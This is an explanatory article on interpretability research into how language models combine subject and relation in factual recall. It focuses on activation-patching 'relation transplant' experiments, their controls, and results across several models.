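# Transplanting relation representations between factual prompts in language models

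## How a language model answers a factual prompt

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. In a relation transplant, researchers record part of the model's internal state while it processes one factual prompt, copy that state into a run on another prompt, and check whether the model now supplies a different kind of fact. They use such experiments to find out how a model combines the subject of a factual prompt with the prompt's indication of which property of that subject to give.

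Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a capable model continues with "Paris". This fact has three parts: a subject (France), a relation (capital of) and an attribute (Paris), which many papers call the object. Changing only the relation to "official language of" makes the right answer French, while changing only the subject to Germany makes it Berlin. If the model represents the subject and relation separately at some point before it answers, an experimenter should be able to change one there without changing the other. The attempt should fail if the model mixes them from the start.

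### From tokens to a prediction

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Models differ in how they do this. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool for experiments of this kind, notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The words in the France prompt are common, so each is usually one token.

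Each token becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and these vectors pass through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions: a head working at "is" can put most of its weight on "France" and bring in a vector computed from the state there. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and moves nothing sideways. Both parts add their output to what was there before, so that the state at position *i* after layer *ℓ* is

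$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where *a* is the attention output and *m* the MLP output. The running sum at a position is its residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and the scores into probabilities. With luck "Paris" comes out on top.

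A causal mask prevents each position from attending to later ones, so the state at "capital" is the same whether the prompt goes on to France or to Japan. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) gives an example with the subject first. The states over "Mozart's" are identical in "Mozart's mother is" and "Mozart's father is", so they cannot determine whether the answer is Maria or Leopold. In the France prompt, "France" follows "capital of", so its state may already contain some information about the relation. The model predicts the next token from the state at the final position, here the token "is", so any information it uses about France and about capitals must reach that state. The two must be combined there if they were not combined earlier.

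### The three-step account

The usual starting hypothesis about how a model combines the subject and the relation comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). They studied about 1,200 factual prompts in each of two models, a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, and kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. Their account has three steps.

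First, the early layers add information associated with the subject to the state at the subject's last token. In the France prompt, this might include Paris, French, Europe and the euro. To measure this, Geva and colleagues converted the state into vocabulary scores, took the top 50 tokens and counted how many also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the upper layers, nearly half did. Switching off the early MLPs cut this share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30 percent.

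Second, information about the relation reaches the final position before information about the subject does. The evidence comes from attention knockout, which blocks the final position from attending to certain earlier positions over a window of several layers and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. Blocking the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking the non-subject tokens lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, and the critical layers were earlier.

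Third, attention heads extract the attribute from the enriched subject. In 68.2 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, the model's eventual answer was the top-scoring token in at least one layer's attention output at the final position. Blocking attention to the subject reduced this to 30.2 percent, and blocking attention to the non-subject tokens reduced it to 31.5 percent, so the step needs both. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so the heads do more than pass along whatever was most prominent there. Geva and colleagues suggest viewing the final-position state at this stage as a query to the subject about the relation.

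That suggestion makes transplants interesting, since a query might work on a different subject. But the evidence for it has gaps. "Relation" here means every token outside the subject, including function words. Almost a third of the GPT-2 prompts showed no extraction by attention. The paper also acknowledges that converting an intermediate state into vocabulary scores only approximates the state's content, especially in early layers.

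### Later refinements

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, treat a similar account as standard and list the work that has complicated it, much of which concerns the third step.

Researchers disagree about what information moves from "France" to "is". On the account above, it is mostly the attribute. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) finds that it is often the name of the country. In GPT-2 small, two heads in the tenth and eleventh of its twelve layers carry "France" to the final position, and a late MLP then pushes the state towards "Paris", like a function get_capital applied to its argument. One of the two heads can also turn countries into capitals by itself. If this is right, the relation influences the answer at least partly by changing what a late MLP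 computes, rather than by directing attention.

The balance between attention and MLPs also varies between models. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, found that MLPs did much of the extraction in two multilingual models, although attention still dominated for English. They also found that information from the non-subject tokens peaked twice in EuroLLM, once in the early layers and once in the late ones, so it does not always arrive strictly first. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLPs are key to storing facts in GPT-type models, whereas attention matters more in the Qwen family.

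Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found several mechanisms in Pythia-2.8b that each add a little to the score of the right answer. Some heads attend to the subject and add its attributes whatever the relation is, so they raise the score of "basketball" even in a prompt about which country Michael Jordan comes from. Other heads attend to the relation words and add many attributes of the right type, such as capital cities, almost regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and MLPs also raise attributes of the right type. The model answers "Paris" because all the contributions favour it. This poses a harder problem for the idea of a query, because on this view part of what the relation contributes is a general push towards cities, which needs no lookup.

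*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for some relations, a single linear transformation of the subject's state approximates the step from subject to attribute well. No such approximation works for many other relations, even when the model answers correctly.

All of these versions still need something at or near the final position that makes the model produce capitals rather than languages or currencies, but they differ in what it acts on.

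### Reading a state and changing it

The obvious way to tell whether the state at "is" contains the relation is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes internal states as input and predicts some property of the prompt. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its weaknesses. Relations are quite easy to probe for. Popovič and Färber trained linear probes on the outputs of individual attention heads. With five relations to choose from and five training examples of each, the probes were right about 91 percent of the time in Llama-3.1-8B.

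A result like that shows that the information is present but leaves open whether the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out in its review of the field that a probe may detect something that only correlates with the relation, and that later layers may never use what it detects. Popovič and Färber likewise warn that their analysis of which heads and tokens matter explains the probe's decision, not the model's computation.

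A probe may recover information that doesn't affect a model's output, and miss information that does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the states at the object positions flipped the answer, though probes recovered little from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count from those positions with high accuracy, but changing the states no longer affected the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that the features most aligned with a probe for true and false statements need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

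The alternative is to change the state and watch the output. Activation patching does this with two prompts and three runs:

1. Run the model on a donor prompt and save its internal states.
2. Run it on a receiver prompt and note the answer.
3. Run the receiver prompt again, but overwrite the state at one layer and position with the saved one.

If the answer in the third run shifts towards the donor's, the copied state was enough to cause the shift. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the choice of prompts determines what the test can find. "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" differ in the landmark, so patching between them locates where the model processes the subject. If both prompts are about the Colosseum, but one is about its city and the other its country, patching locates what determines which attribute the model recalls.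 The test can't detect how the model handles anything the two prompts have in common.

Copying a state from a prompt that produces some behaviour into one that does not tests whether the state is sufficient for that behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the original state was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show with toy circuits that a state can pass one test and fail the other. After the last layer, the final-position state fully determines the prediction, so copying it always transfers the donor's answer. Only patches at earlier layers can therefore separate the relation from the answer.

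*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) used patching on four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, with pairs of prompts that had the same relation and different subjects, such as the capitals of France and Japan. In the early and middle layers, copying the state at the subject's token from one prompt (the donor) into the other switched the answer to the donor's in 90 to 100 percent of cases. Copying the state at the final position did so in about 2.4 percent. In the late layers the pattern reversed. The subject's identity is therefore available from the beginning, but for much of the computation it does not control the final position. Patching reveals this delay, whereas a probe trained on the subject's token would have shown only that the information was present early.

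Patching identifies states that influence the answer but does not establish what those states contain, and its results hold only for the kinds of prompt tested.

### The relation code

The relation code is whatever in the final-position state causes later layers to produce one kind of attribute rather than another, such as the capital rather than the language or currency in the prompt about France. Because this definition is causal, it excludes patterns that a probe can read but no later layer uses. It does not specify whether the code occupies a separate part of the vector or depends on the subject.

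Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024) give evidence for a relation representation that carries no subject information in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*. They added noise to the relation words in a prompt, which lowered the probability of the right answer, then restored one internal state at a time to its clean value and measured how much of the probability returned. They did the same with noise on the subject. In Mistral-7b-instruct, averaged over 22 relations, restoring the final-position state in layers 0 to 3 helped in neither case. From about layer 4 to layer 15, it helped when the relation was noisy but not when the subject was. From layer 16 on, it helped in both cases. Layers 4 to 15 are therefore the place to look for such a representation. However, this result alone does not show that the states in those layers are free of subject information, because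 they may contain some that is too weak to raise the probability by itself.

The relation code is easy to confuse with the states of the relation words, the vectors at "capital" and "of", from which it presumably comes. Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, ran a similar noise-and-restore test on Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b and found the strongest relation effects at the relation words themselves, in roughly the first ten layers. They call these states relation vectors, but the states sit at a different position from the relation code. The two are hardest to tell apart when a prompt ends on its relation words. For instance, *Beyond Importance* (2026) finds that the first MLP of GPT-2 small is sensitive to the relation at the final token, with examples like "X is a citizen of" and "X performs". The last word differs between these prompts,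 so such an early effect may reflect little more than that word. "The capital of France is" avoids this problem because "is" could end a prompt about anything. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) tested models finetuned on new facts, using questions whose last token was neither a relation word nor its preposition, and found that retrieval still took place at the last token.

The representation of the answer is distinct from that of the relation, even though both appear at the same position. Once the state at "is" points towards "Paris", one could in a sense infer that the prompt asked for a capital, but transplanting that state would also transfer "Paris". In the two 32-layer models that Wang and Xu studied, states carrying the answer appear at the final token from about layer 15, which agrees well with where Wang and colleagues saw the subject begin to matter at that token.

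The relation code most closely resembles a function vector. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, build one from prompts that contain worked examples, such as a list of countries each followed by its capital. They average the outputs of a small set of attention heads (ten in GPT-J) over many such prompts, sum the averages, and add the result to the state of a new prompt, which makes the model perform the same task there. An experimenter constructs a function vector from demonstrations, whereas the relation code forms during an ordinary run on a prompt that states its relation in words. Fierro and colleagues use the term more loosely. They call the final-position state of a plain factual prompt a function vector because, in their multilingual models, it determines both what the model extracts from the subject and the language of the answer.

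## What a transplant test is and what its outcomes mean

A transplant test checks whether the relation representation formed in one prompt works on the subject of another. The donor prompt has a subject $s_1$ and a relation $r_1$, and the receiver prompt has $s_2$ and $r_2$. The experimenter uses activation patching at the final token position, replacing the receiver's state after layer $\ell$ with the donor's state after the same layer, and then runs the remaining layers. If the donor's state determines which kind of attribute those layers produce, but not whose attribute, the model should give the attribute that $r_1$ assigns to $s_2$.

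In symbols, let $n$ be the receiver's final position, $L$ the number of layers, and $F_k$ whatever the attention heads and the MLP of layer $k$ add together. The transplant sets

$$\tilde{x}_n^{\ell} = x_{\mathrm{final}}^{\ell}(s_1, r_1)$$

and every later layer $k = \ell+1, \dots, L$ computes

$$\tilde{x}_n^{k} = \tilde{x}_n^{k-1} + F_k\left(x_1^{k-1}, \dots, x_{n-1}^{k-1}, \tilde{x}_n^{k-1}\right)$$

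A tilde marks a state that the transplant has changed. The causal mask keeps earlier positions from reading the final one, so the states at positions 1 to $n-1$ are the same as in an ordinary run on the receiver and have no tilde. The prediction comes from $\tilde{x}_n^{L}$.

Experimenters repeat the transplant at many layers. Before the first layer, the state at "is" contains little more than the word "is", which both prompts share, so the transplant changes almost nothing. A transplant after the last layer always gives the donor's answer, so only the layers in between are informative.

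The papers use different names for the two prompts, which makes them easy to misread side by side. Wang and colleagues call the receiver the "source" prompt, while Heimersheim and Nanda use "source" for the donor.

### The four answers

For example, the donor could be "The capital of France is" and the receiver "The official language of Germany is". Fierro and colleagues use almost the same pair. The two subjects and two relations give four possible attributes, and each is a different outcome.

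An answer of "Berlin" indicates relation transfer, meaning that the model has applied the donor's relation to the receiver's subject. The transplanted state was enough to switch the relation, but any information it contained about France did not replace Germany as the subject.

If the model outputs Paris, the outcome is called answer copying. We can't tell from the output alone whether the transplanted state already contained Paris. It may instead have contained France and the request for a capital, with a later layer looking up the answer.

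German is the retained answer. If a transplant in the early layers produces it, the donor's state probably does not yet contain a relation code. In higher layers, the state may contain the code, but later layers may use the receiver's own words to restore the old relation.

An answer of French would mean that the subject had moved without the relation. This should be rare if the relation reaches the final position first. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ran a very similar test with translation prompts in Llama 2 7B. The correct answer was "book" in Italian for the donor prompt and "lemon" in Chinese for the receiver prompt. Transplants up to layer 11 left the answer as lemon in Chinese, those at layers 12 to 16 gave lemon in Italian, and later ones gave book in Italian. Book in Chinese, the counterpart of French here, did not appear in these transplants,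 but did when they overwrote the states at the word to be translated instead of the final position. With factual prompts, this outcome might appear for grammatical relations such as "past tense of". For those relations, Wang and colleagues found in their noise-and-restore test that the subject had an effect at the final position from the first layer, before the relation did.

The model can also produce something outside these four, such as Madrid or a stray article. A study should report how often that happens, because a low rate of relation transfer could mean either that the model still answers German or that the transplant has disrupted its output. Not every study separates the outcomes. Fierro and colleagues count all four. Agarwal has classes for the retained answer, relation transfer and the donor's answer, plus a "mixed" class, so an answer like French would not be identified separately.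 Wang and colleagues track only the equivalents of Berlin and Paris, so when both score zero in the early layers, those scores alone don't show whether the model gave the receiver's own answer or nonsense.

Studies also score the outcome differently. Agarwal checks the answer the model generates when it always picks the most probable token. Wang and colleagues record the rank of each candidate answer, which also captures near misses. Dumas and colleagues add up the probabilities of the first tokens of every acceptable word, so both *magasin* and *boutique* count as French translations of "shop". Because most of these measures use only the first token of the answer, Fierro and colleagues add any article or filler word to the prompt so that the next token is the start of the attribute.

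### Which parts of the prompts differ

The four outcomes are distinct only if the donor and receiver differ in both subject and relation. For example, relation transfer gives $A(s_2, r_1)$ and answer copying gives $A(s_1, r_1)$, where $A(s, r)$ is the attribute that relation $r$ assigns to subject $s$. These are the same when $s_1 = s_2$.

| What differs | Donor | Receiver | Relation transfer | Answer copying | Retained answer | Subject moves alone |
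|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and relation | capital of France | language of Germany | Berlin | Paris | German | French |
| Relation only | capital of Germany | language of Germany | Berlin | Berlin | German | German |
| Subject only | capital of France | capital of Germany | Berlin | Paris | Berlin | Paris |

Suppose an experimenter moves a state from "The capital of Germany is" into "The official language of Germany is" and the model answers Berlin. The state may have carried a general request for a capital, which the later layers applied to Germany, or it may have carried Berlin itself. Both would produce the same answer, so better measurement cannot distinguish them. The pair of prompts about the Colosseum's city and country has the same limitation.

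The confound also changes how the success rate varies across layers. When both prompts have the same subject, the rate can rise in the middle layers and stay high to the end, because copying the donor's answer counts as a success. When the subjects differ, the rate of relation transfer must fall again once the transplant makes the model output the donor's answer.

A transplant test can distinguish relation transfer from answer copying if the donor and receiver prompts have different subjects. Agarwal began with same-subject pairs, such as transplanting a state from "the language of France" into "the capital of France", and counted "French" as success. Agarwal then took the donor state from "the language of Japan" instead, so that "French" would indicate relation transfer and "Japanese" would indicate answer copying. In the middle layers, the model mostly answered "French". Wang and colleagues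 used different subjects from the start. For each relation, they took eleven subjects, used one in the donor prompt and combined the other ten with arbitrary other relations to make receiver prompts, then rotated the roles. The donor's subject never appears in its receivers, so if the model gives the donor's answer, the transplant must have carried subject information.

A same-subject pair can also be informative if the two prompts are in different languages. Fierro and colleagues move a state from "France's capital is" into a Spanish prompt about the official language of France. If the model answers with the Spanish spelling, París, it has not simply copied the donor's English word, but the state might still have encoded the city in a form common to both languages.

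Pairs that differ only in the subject have the opposite problem. They can't test whether a relation has moved, because the donor and receiver prompts share the same relation. An output of "Berlin" could reflect either relation transfer or the receiver's retained answer. Such pairs are useful for finding the layer at which the donor's subject or answer starts to determine the output, and Agarwal uses them for that.

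### One layer or every layer up to it

Wang and colleagues carry out the replacement differently from the others. They slide a pointer up through the layers and replace every final-position state up to it, whereas Agarwal and Fierro and colleagues replace the state at one layer. This looks like a much heavier intervention, but for the first predicted token the two procedures give the same result:

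1. The final-position state after one layer can affect only the final position in later layers. The causal mask stops every earlier position from reading it.
2. Suppose the experimenter overwrites the final-position states after layers 1, 2 and so on up to $\ell$. The replaced state after layer 1 affects what layer 2 computes at the final position, but the experimenter then throws that result away by overwriting the state after layer 2. The same happens at each step up to $\ell$.
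3. After layer $\ell$, the final position therefore has the donor's state and all earlier positions have the receiver's. Overwriting layer $\ell$ alone produces exactly this arrangement.
4. Layers $\ell+1$ to $L$ compute the first prediction from these states and nothing else, so they produce the same scores for every token.

Results from the two procedures are thus directly comparable. When Wang and colleagues report accuracy for a pointer between layers 9 and 17, the figure describes what single transplants at those layers would do. It does not mean that the model needs donor states from many layers at once. Success at layer 12 also does not mean that layer 12 produced the relation code, because a state copied at one layer already includes the effects of everything below it, as Heimersheim and Nanda note about patching in general.

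Cumulative and single-layer replacement are equivalent only for the first generated token. To produce the second, the model attends from a new position to the old final position at every layer, including those below $\ell$. The states at those lower layers come from the donor after a cumulative replacement but from the receiver after a single-layer one, so the continuation of "Buenos" could in principle differ.

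It also fails at earlier positions. The final position can get information from the state at "Germany" in many layers, so overwriting that state at one layer doesn't remove what the final position has already received from lower layers. When Dumas and colleagues overwrote the states at the word to be translated, they replaced layer $j$ and every layer above it, because the final position seemed to receive the concept over several layers. Doing the same at the final position would be uninformative, because it would also replace the last layer's state and so always give the donor's answer.

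### The receiver's own relation words

Wang and colleagues say the choice of the receiver's relation doesn't matter because the donor's relation will overwrite it. This is true of the state they replace, but they leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. In the second equation above, each layer after $\ell$ still takes $x_1$ to $x_{n-1}$ as input, including the states at "official", "language" and "of".

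Later layers do seem to use the relation words. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), which studies factual recall across languages, repeats the attention knockout of Geva and colleagues with the relation words marked by hand. Blocking the final position's attention to the relation words in layers 10 to 20 significantly reduced performance, as did blocking its attention to the subject. After a transplant near the bottom of that range, the final position could attend to "official language of" again in several later layers. The heads that Chughtai and colleagues found to promote typical answers to a relation could then continue to promote languages. The size of this effect is hard to predict, because the transplanted state also changes where heads at the final position attend.

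A failed transplant is ambiguous because the donor's state may have lacked a usable relation code, or the relation stated in the receiver prompt may have overridden it. A success is stronger evidence of a usable code because the model gives a capital even though the receiver prompt is still about a language. A receiver prompt that names only a subject removes this competition, but then the test no longer shows whether the transplanted code can displace another relation.

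Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, examined this conflict in tasks where the answer is in the prompt rather than in the model's memory. In one case, the donor prompt's question was about the main character's name and the receiver's was about the season of its story. After the transplant, Pythia-2.8b assigned an average probability of 0.69 to the name of the receiver's character and almost none to the season, even though the question about the season was still in the text. They then ran a third prompt, without a transplant, that paired the receiver's story with the donor's question. The attention heads that fetch the answer behaved similarly in both runs, with slightly weaker effects after the transplant. For the worked example, this third prompt would be "The capital of Germany is", and Berlin's probability on it is the natural ceiling for a transplant.

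When the relation comes first in a prompt, the state at "Germany" may already favour languages. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a template that puts the subject first, "Given Germany, the official language of this one is". When they tried relation-first templates in their noise-and-restore test, the relation's effect still appeared at the final position before the subject's did, but the gap was less obvious.

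Wang and Xu tested prompts with the subject first and with the relation first because the states might mix information about the two, but they replaced the states at the relation words. When the relation comes first, the causal mask keeps information about the subject out of those states, so moving them is much like retyping the relation words. The state at the final position can contain information about both, so a transplant there is the better test of whether the relation is represented separately from the subject.

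### Controls

A self-patch uses the same prompt as donor and receiver. It should change nothing, so any change means the code is faulty. In Agarwal's four models, at least 99.2 percent of self-patches left the answer unchanged.

Random vectors test whether any disturbance at the final position would produce the result. Agarwal's Gaussian vectors yielded relation transfer or the donor's answer in at most 0.8 percent of cases. This control is easy to beat, because a random vector is unlike anything the later layers normally receive and seems unlikely to produce a specific correct capital. The control matters more for measures based on shifts in probability. *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which random vectors of matched length shifted a model's output more than purpose-built ones did. Its own experiments transfer the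 effect of replacing an entity and compare it with both the transferred effect of a different replacement and random changes.

Unrelated donors are a stricter check because their states come from real prompts. A state from "The past tense of walk is" should not make the model name the capital of Germany. In Agarwal's experiments, unrelated donors produced relation transfer in at most 3 percent of cases at any layer, but in the late layers they overwrote the receiver's answer in 92 to 97 percent of cases. Almost any donor therefore produces late answer copying, so the copying reveals little about facts in particular.

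The transplant might only erase the request for a language, leaving the model to answer with whatever it most readily associates with Germany, such as Berlin. The subject heads that Chughtai and colleagues describe often put attributes the prompt didn't ask for among a model's top few predictions. A donor with a third relation, such as the currency of France, tests for this. It should produce the euro if the relation has moved, but Berlin if Berlin appears only because it is prominent.

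Experimenters also restrict the test to facts that the model knows. Otherwise, a failure to produce "Berlin" might show only that the model cannot name Germany's capital. This restriction can exclude many facts. Mistral-7b-instruct passed Wang and colleagues' filter on 230 of 253 capitals but only 67 of 298 company heads, and the multilingual model XGLM completed 1,812 of the 4,147 English facts that Fierro and colleagues tried. The results then describe facts that the model recalls easily. Ideally, the filter checks that the model knows the fact the transplant should produce, as well as the two facts in the prompts. For pairs that differ in both subject and relation, Fierro and colleagues require the dataset to list the fact the transplant should produce, but the model may not know every listed fact.

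The possible answers must differ, and if the study checks only the first token, their first tokens must differ. A donor about the official language of France and a receiver about the capital of Monaco would bring back the same-subject confound, because French is the official language of both countries. Luxembourg's capital shares the country's name, so a model that repeats the subject would appear to have recalled the capital. Fierro and colleagues require distinct spellings when they count predicted answers, and they drop facts whose answer already appears in the prompt, such as the developer of Microsoft Outlook. Dumas and colleagues require the answers they track to have different first tokens.

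The last control is a baseline for guessing. A transplant could push the model towards common answers to the donor's relation without making it look up the receiver's subject. If 12 of 30 receiver countries have Spanish as their official language, a model that always answers "Spanish" scores 40 percent. The baseline should therefore be the score from always giving the most common answer, or the score of the model's outputs after shuffling them among the subjects. Variengien and Winsor instead set zero at the accuracy of answering a randomly chosen question about the right story. The counterpart here would be naming a random attribute of Germany, which controls for guessing the relation but not for guessing a typical capital. Guessing is less of a problem for relations with many possible answers. Always answering with the same capital would be right for one country at most, so 80 percent transfer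 on capitals is much stronger evidence than 80 percent on continents.

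## Can the relation be moved without the subject?

The relation is separable from the subject if, at some layer, a transplant of the whole final-position state carries the donor's relation into the receiver and leaves the donor's subject behind. After a transplant from "The capital of France is" into "The official language of Germany is", the model would answer Berlin. For a set of $N$ pairs of prompts, let $y_i^{\ell}$ be the model's answer to receiver $i$ after a transplant at layer $\ell$. The rates of relation transfer and answer copying are

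$$T_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[y_i^{\ell} = A(s_2^i, r_1^i)\right], \qquad C_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[y_i^{\ell} = A(s_1^i, r_1^i)\right]$$

where each bracket counts as 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Separability requires a layer at which $T_\ell$ comes close to the model's accuracy on the same questions typed out in full, while $C_\ell$ stays close to zero. If the final position only ever held the relation and the subject together, $T_\ell$ would be low at every layer. The answers would go straight from German to Paris as the experimenter moved the transplant upwards.

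The test is strict in one way, because it moves one donor's entire state, including everything in it about France. Averaging over many donors, as Todd and colleagues do to make a function vector, would cancel most of the information specific to any one subject. But a state can pass the test and still contain information about France, as long as that information doesn't change the answer.

### Transfer in the middle layers

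Variengien and Winsor ran an early, broad set of these transplants, which they call request-patching. They built 15 retrieval tasks, most of them with the answer in the prompt, and tested 18 models, from GPT-2 small (125 million parameters) to Llama 2 70b. On their questions about short stories in Pythia-2.8b, transplants below layer 13 left the answer unchanged. With transplants at layers 15 and 16, the model answered the donor's question about the receiver's story as accurately as it answers ordinary prompts. With transplants after layer 27, it gave the donor's own answer with more than 80 percent of the usual probability.

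The other models behaved similarly. At the best layer, the answer to the donor's question based on the receiver's text reached at least 70 percent of its normal probability in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task. Alexandre Variengien writes in a blog post about the work that the figure exceeded 90 percent in 56 of them.

Two of the tasks require the model to recall facts that aren't in the prompt. Variengien and Winsor collected 94 countries and 243 famous people, with three questions about each. They built their own sets because existing collections of facts contain many relations that apply to only some subjects. For example, a country has a capital city but an athlete does not. Transplants in the middle layers again changed the relation and kept the subject. In Llama 2 70b, the effect on factual recall was strongest at layer 42 of 80.

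These two sets could have been cleaner. Each prompt included other questions and their answers before the test question. The experimenters also paired donor and receiver prompts at random, so about one pair in three would have had the same relation in both prompts. In those pairs, transferring the relation gives the same answer as keeping the original one. Their accuracy measure allows for this by correcting for random guesses.

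Wang and colleagues tested plain factual relations and reported separate results for ten of them. Their "target" accuracy is the rate of relation transfer, and their "reference" accuracy is the rate of answer copying. They don't name the model that produced these figures, but they compare the figures with layer stages from Mistral-7b-instruct, which has 32 layers. Six of the ten relations appear here, with the percentage for relation transfer before the slash and the percentage for answer copying after it. Each figure is an average over the layers in its range.

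| Relation | Layers 5–8 | Layers 9–17 | Layers 18–32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 7.5 / 0 | 88.3 / 3.5 | 3.3 / 94.1 |
| Currency of a country | 5.0 / 0 | 91.3 / 4.1 | 6.3 / 95.3 |
| Language of a country | 4.8 / 0 | 85.5 / 4.1 | 2.6 / 97.5 |
| Colour of a food | 5.0 / 0 | 84.7 / 5.9 | 2.4 / 93.3 |
| Band of a singer | 6.5 / 0 | 86.7 / 4.5 | 4.3 / 93.3 |
| Company behind a product | 8.3 / 0 | 82.3 / 8.5 | 2.9 / 92.9 |

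In layers 1 to 4, the model gave neither answer for any relation. In layers 9 to 17, relation transfer averaged about 86 percent across the ten relations and was at least 82 percent for each. Above layer 17, average transfer fell to 4 percent, while answer copying rose from 5 to 93 percent. Wang and colleagues took their subjects from facts that the model recalls correctly, so the highest possible transfer rate should be close to 100 percent. Answer copying accounts for about 5 of the 14 missing points, and the rest are answers that they didn't count separately.

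The low rates in layers 5 to 8 are a little surprising, since the noise-and-restore test found a relation effect from about layer 4 (layer 5 in the table, which counts from 1). But in that test noise had corrupted the relation words, so even a weak relation code had no competing signal. In a transplant, the code probably has to be strong enough to override the receiver's own relation words.

It is also unclear how strong the competing receiver relation was in the middle layers. The arbitrary receiver relations gave prompts like "Given banana, the height of this food is" and others about the taste of a blueberry or the hobby of Robert Plant. These have no single well-known answer, so they may be easier to override than a prompt about the official language of Germany. The template also leaves a hint about the answer in some receiver prompts. For example, a prompt about Ozzy Osbourne's nationality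 still contains the words "this lead singer", which fit well with an answer naming a band.

For currencies, transfer and copying in the late layers add up to 101.6 percent, so some answers must have counted as both. This is presumably because the two countries share a currency, such as the euro, or because the two answers begin with the same token. The overlap this reveals is small, but it means that transfer and copying could not be told apart for some pairs.

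Wang and colleagues also converted final-position states from a few ordinary runs into vocabulary scores. For the capital of France, the top tokens at layer 16 included "city", "towns" and "London", and "Paris" came first only at layer 27. For the sport of the baseball player Roberto Clemente, layer 16 gave football, basketball, tennis and cricket, whereas baseball appeared at layer 27. This would be expected if the state specified the kind of answer before the answer itself. The banana example fits this pattern less well, since "yellow" was already first at layer 16, either because some information about bananas had arrived or because yellow is a common colour for food.

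If the transplanted state doesn't carry the donor's subject, changing that subject shouldn't affect accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting states from the middle layers into prompts that named only a subject, such as "Given Germany,". In both Mistral-7b-instruct and Llama2-7b-chat, accuracy was close to its level on full prompts for most relations, but dropped more for the constellation of a star and the head of a company. Accuracy varied fairly little with the donor's subject.

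### Four more models

Agarwal ran the test on four models from other families or generations, using prompt pairs such as the language of Japan (donor) and the capital of France (receiver). The table gives the rates at the layer where relation transfer was highest, and the layer at which the donor's answer became more common than relation transfer.

| Model | Layers in model | Best layer | Relation transfer | Answer copying | Donor's answer takes over |
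|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 14 | 81.8% | 3.8% | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 14 | 78.8% | 0% | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 26 | 81.1% | 0% | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 20 | 86.4% | 11.4% | 24 |

Agarwal's controls with random vectors and unrelated donors make it hard to attribute this result to a general disturbance. Alternative donors gave the same overall pattern.

Agarwal presents the figures in two experiments, a competition between relation and subject and a "wrong-entity" control. The paper treats their agreement on the best layer in all four models as converging evidence. But as described, both experiments move a state between prompts that differ in both subject and relation, and they use the same example. Their agreement shows that the result is stable but adds little independent support.

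The number of test cases has to be inferred from the published percentages, which all fit a total of 132. The six prompt families that pair up naturally (capital with language, past tense with present participle, and opposite with comparative) also contain 132 prompts. If these are the test cases, only half concern countries, and the rest concern verbs and adjectives. With 132 cases, a rate near 80 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the differences between the four models in relation transfer may well be due to chance.

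The mixture matters because Wang and colleagues excluded grammatical relations, for which their noise-and-restore test had found the subject's effect before the relation's. Transplants of those relations would therefore be expected to carry over the subject too. Agarwal's pooled rates can't show whether grammatical pairs did worse than countries, but they make a general failure unlikely. In a further experiment that covered all eight prompt families, copying the early-layer state at the final position between prompts with different subjects almost never changed the answer. Both findings can be true because restoring a state to a noisy prompt only has to raise the probability of the right answer, whereas a transplant has to replace one answer with another. A weak trace of the subject could be enough to raise the probability but not to change the answer.

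The best layer lies between 44 and 72 percent of the way up these networks, while Wang and colleagues succeeded at layers from about 28 to 53 percent of the way up. Anyone repeating the test on a new model therefore has to search for the right layer.

### Where the subject is meanwhile

A transplant at the final position does not change the states over "Germany". If the later layers still have to read those states, this explains why the model keeps the receiver's subject.

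Agarwal's patches between prompts with the same relation show when control of the answer passes from the subject's token to the final position. Over 83 pairs, patches in late layers succeeded in 88 to 97 percent of cases at the final position, but in only 2 to 4 percent at the subject's token. The final position's success rate overtook that of the subject's token at about layers 18 to 20 in Llama-3.2-3B, 20 to 22 in Llama-3-8B, 32 in Qwen2.5-3B and 24 to 26 in Phi-2.

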